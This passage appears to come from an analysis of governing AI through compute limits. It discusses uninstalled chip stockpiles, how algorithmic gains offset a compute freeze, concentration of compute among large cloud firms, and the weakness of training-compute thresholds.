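Uninstalled chips add to the problem. About 4 million H100-equivalents were waiting to be installed at the end of 2025, enough to raise the working total by a quarter. A ban on new data centers could enlarge this stockpile if factories kept producing chips. Once the ban ended, developers could install the chips quickly and recover much of the lost growth. To prevent this, an agreement would have to cover chip production as well as construction.

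Better algorithms would also weaken a limit on compute. Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year and better methods make each operation 2.5 times as effective. Together they give 12.5-fold growth in effective compute. If a government freezes training compute but methods keep improving at that rate, growth continues at

ln(2.5) ÷ ln(12.5) ≈ 36%

of its earlier pace, measured in doublings. So a complete freeze would remove a little less than two-thirds of the growth.

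Limiting researchers' compute might also slow the development of better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* raises the possibility that compute bottlenecks will limit how much automated research speeds up progress. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are inconclusive, so the size of the slowdown remains uncertain.

### Objections to governing through scarce inputs

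A law aimed at today's bottleneck may be useless in a few years. A loose cap on American chip purchases would do little after 2028 if developers already had more chips than they could power. Governments can reduce this problem by limiting the compute that companies use, but that is harder to measure than chip sales. Export controls on China are less vulnerable because China's electricity supply makes chips likely to stay scarce there for longer.

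Scarcity also favors companies that can pay years in advance. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies' larger budgets might have raised their share even without a shortage, and they rent some of their compute to others. But suppliers that ration chips through prepayments and long contracts make it harder for small companies to compete.

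Concentration leaves regulators with fewer companies to inspect, but it also gives those companies more influence over the rules. A limit on new chips could protect their lead if it let them keep the chips they already owned, so a fair agreement would need some way to give smaller developers access to computing power. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that badly designed compute governance could centralize power.

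Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on this stage for its R1 reasoning model, though it started from an expensive existing model. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

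These examples are a serious problem for rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, because a developer can improve a model considerably while staying below the threshold. They are less of a problem for limits on a company's total compute, because developers still need chips to run experiments, refine their models and serve users. Moonshot, for example, expects to release models half as often without its rented chips.
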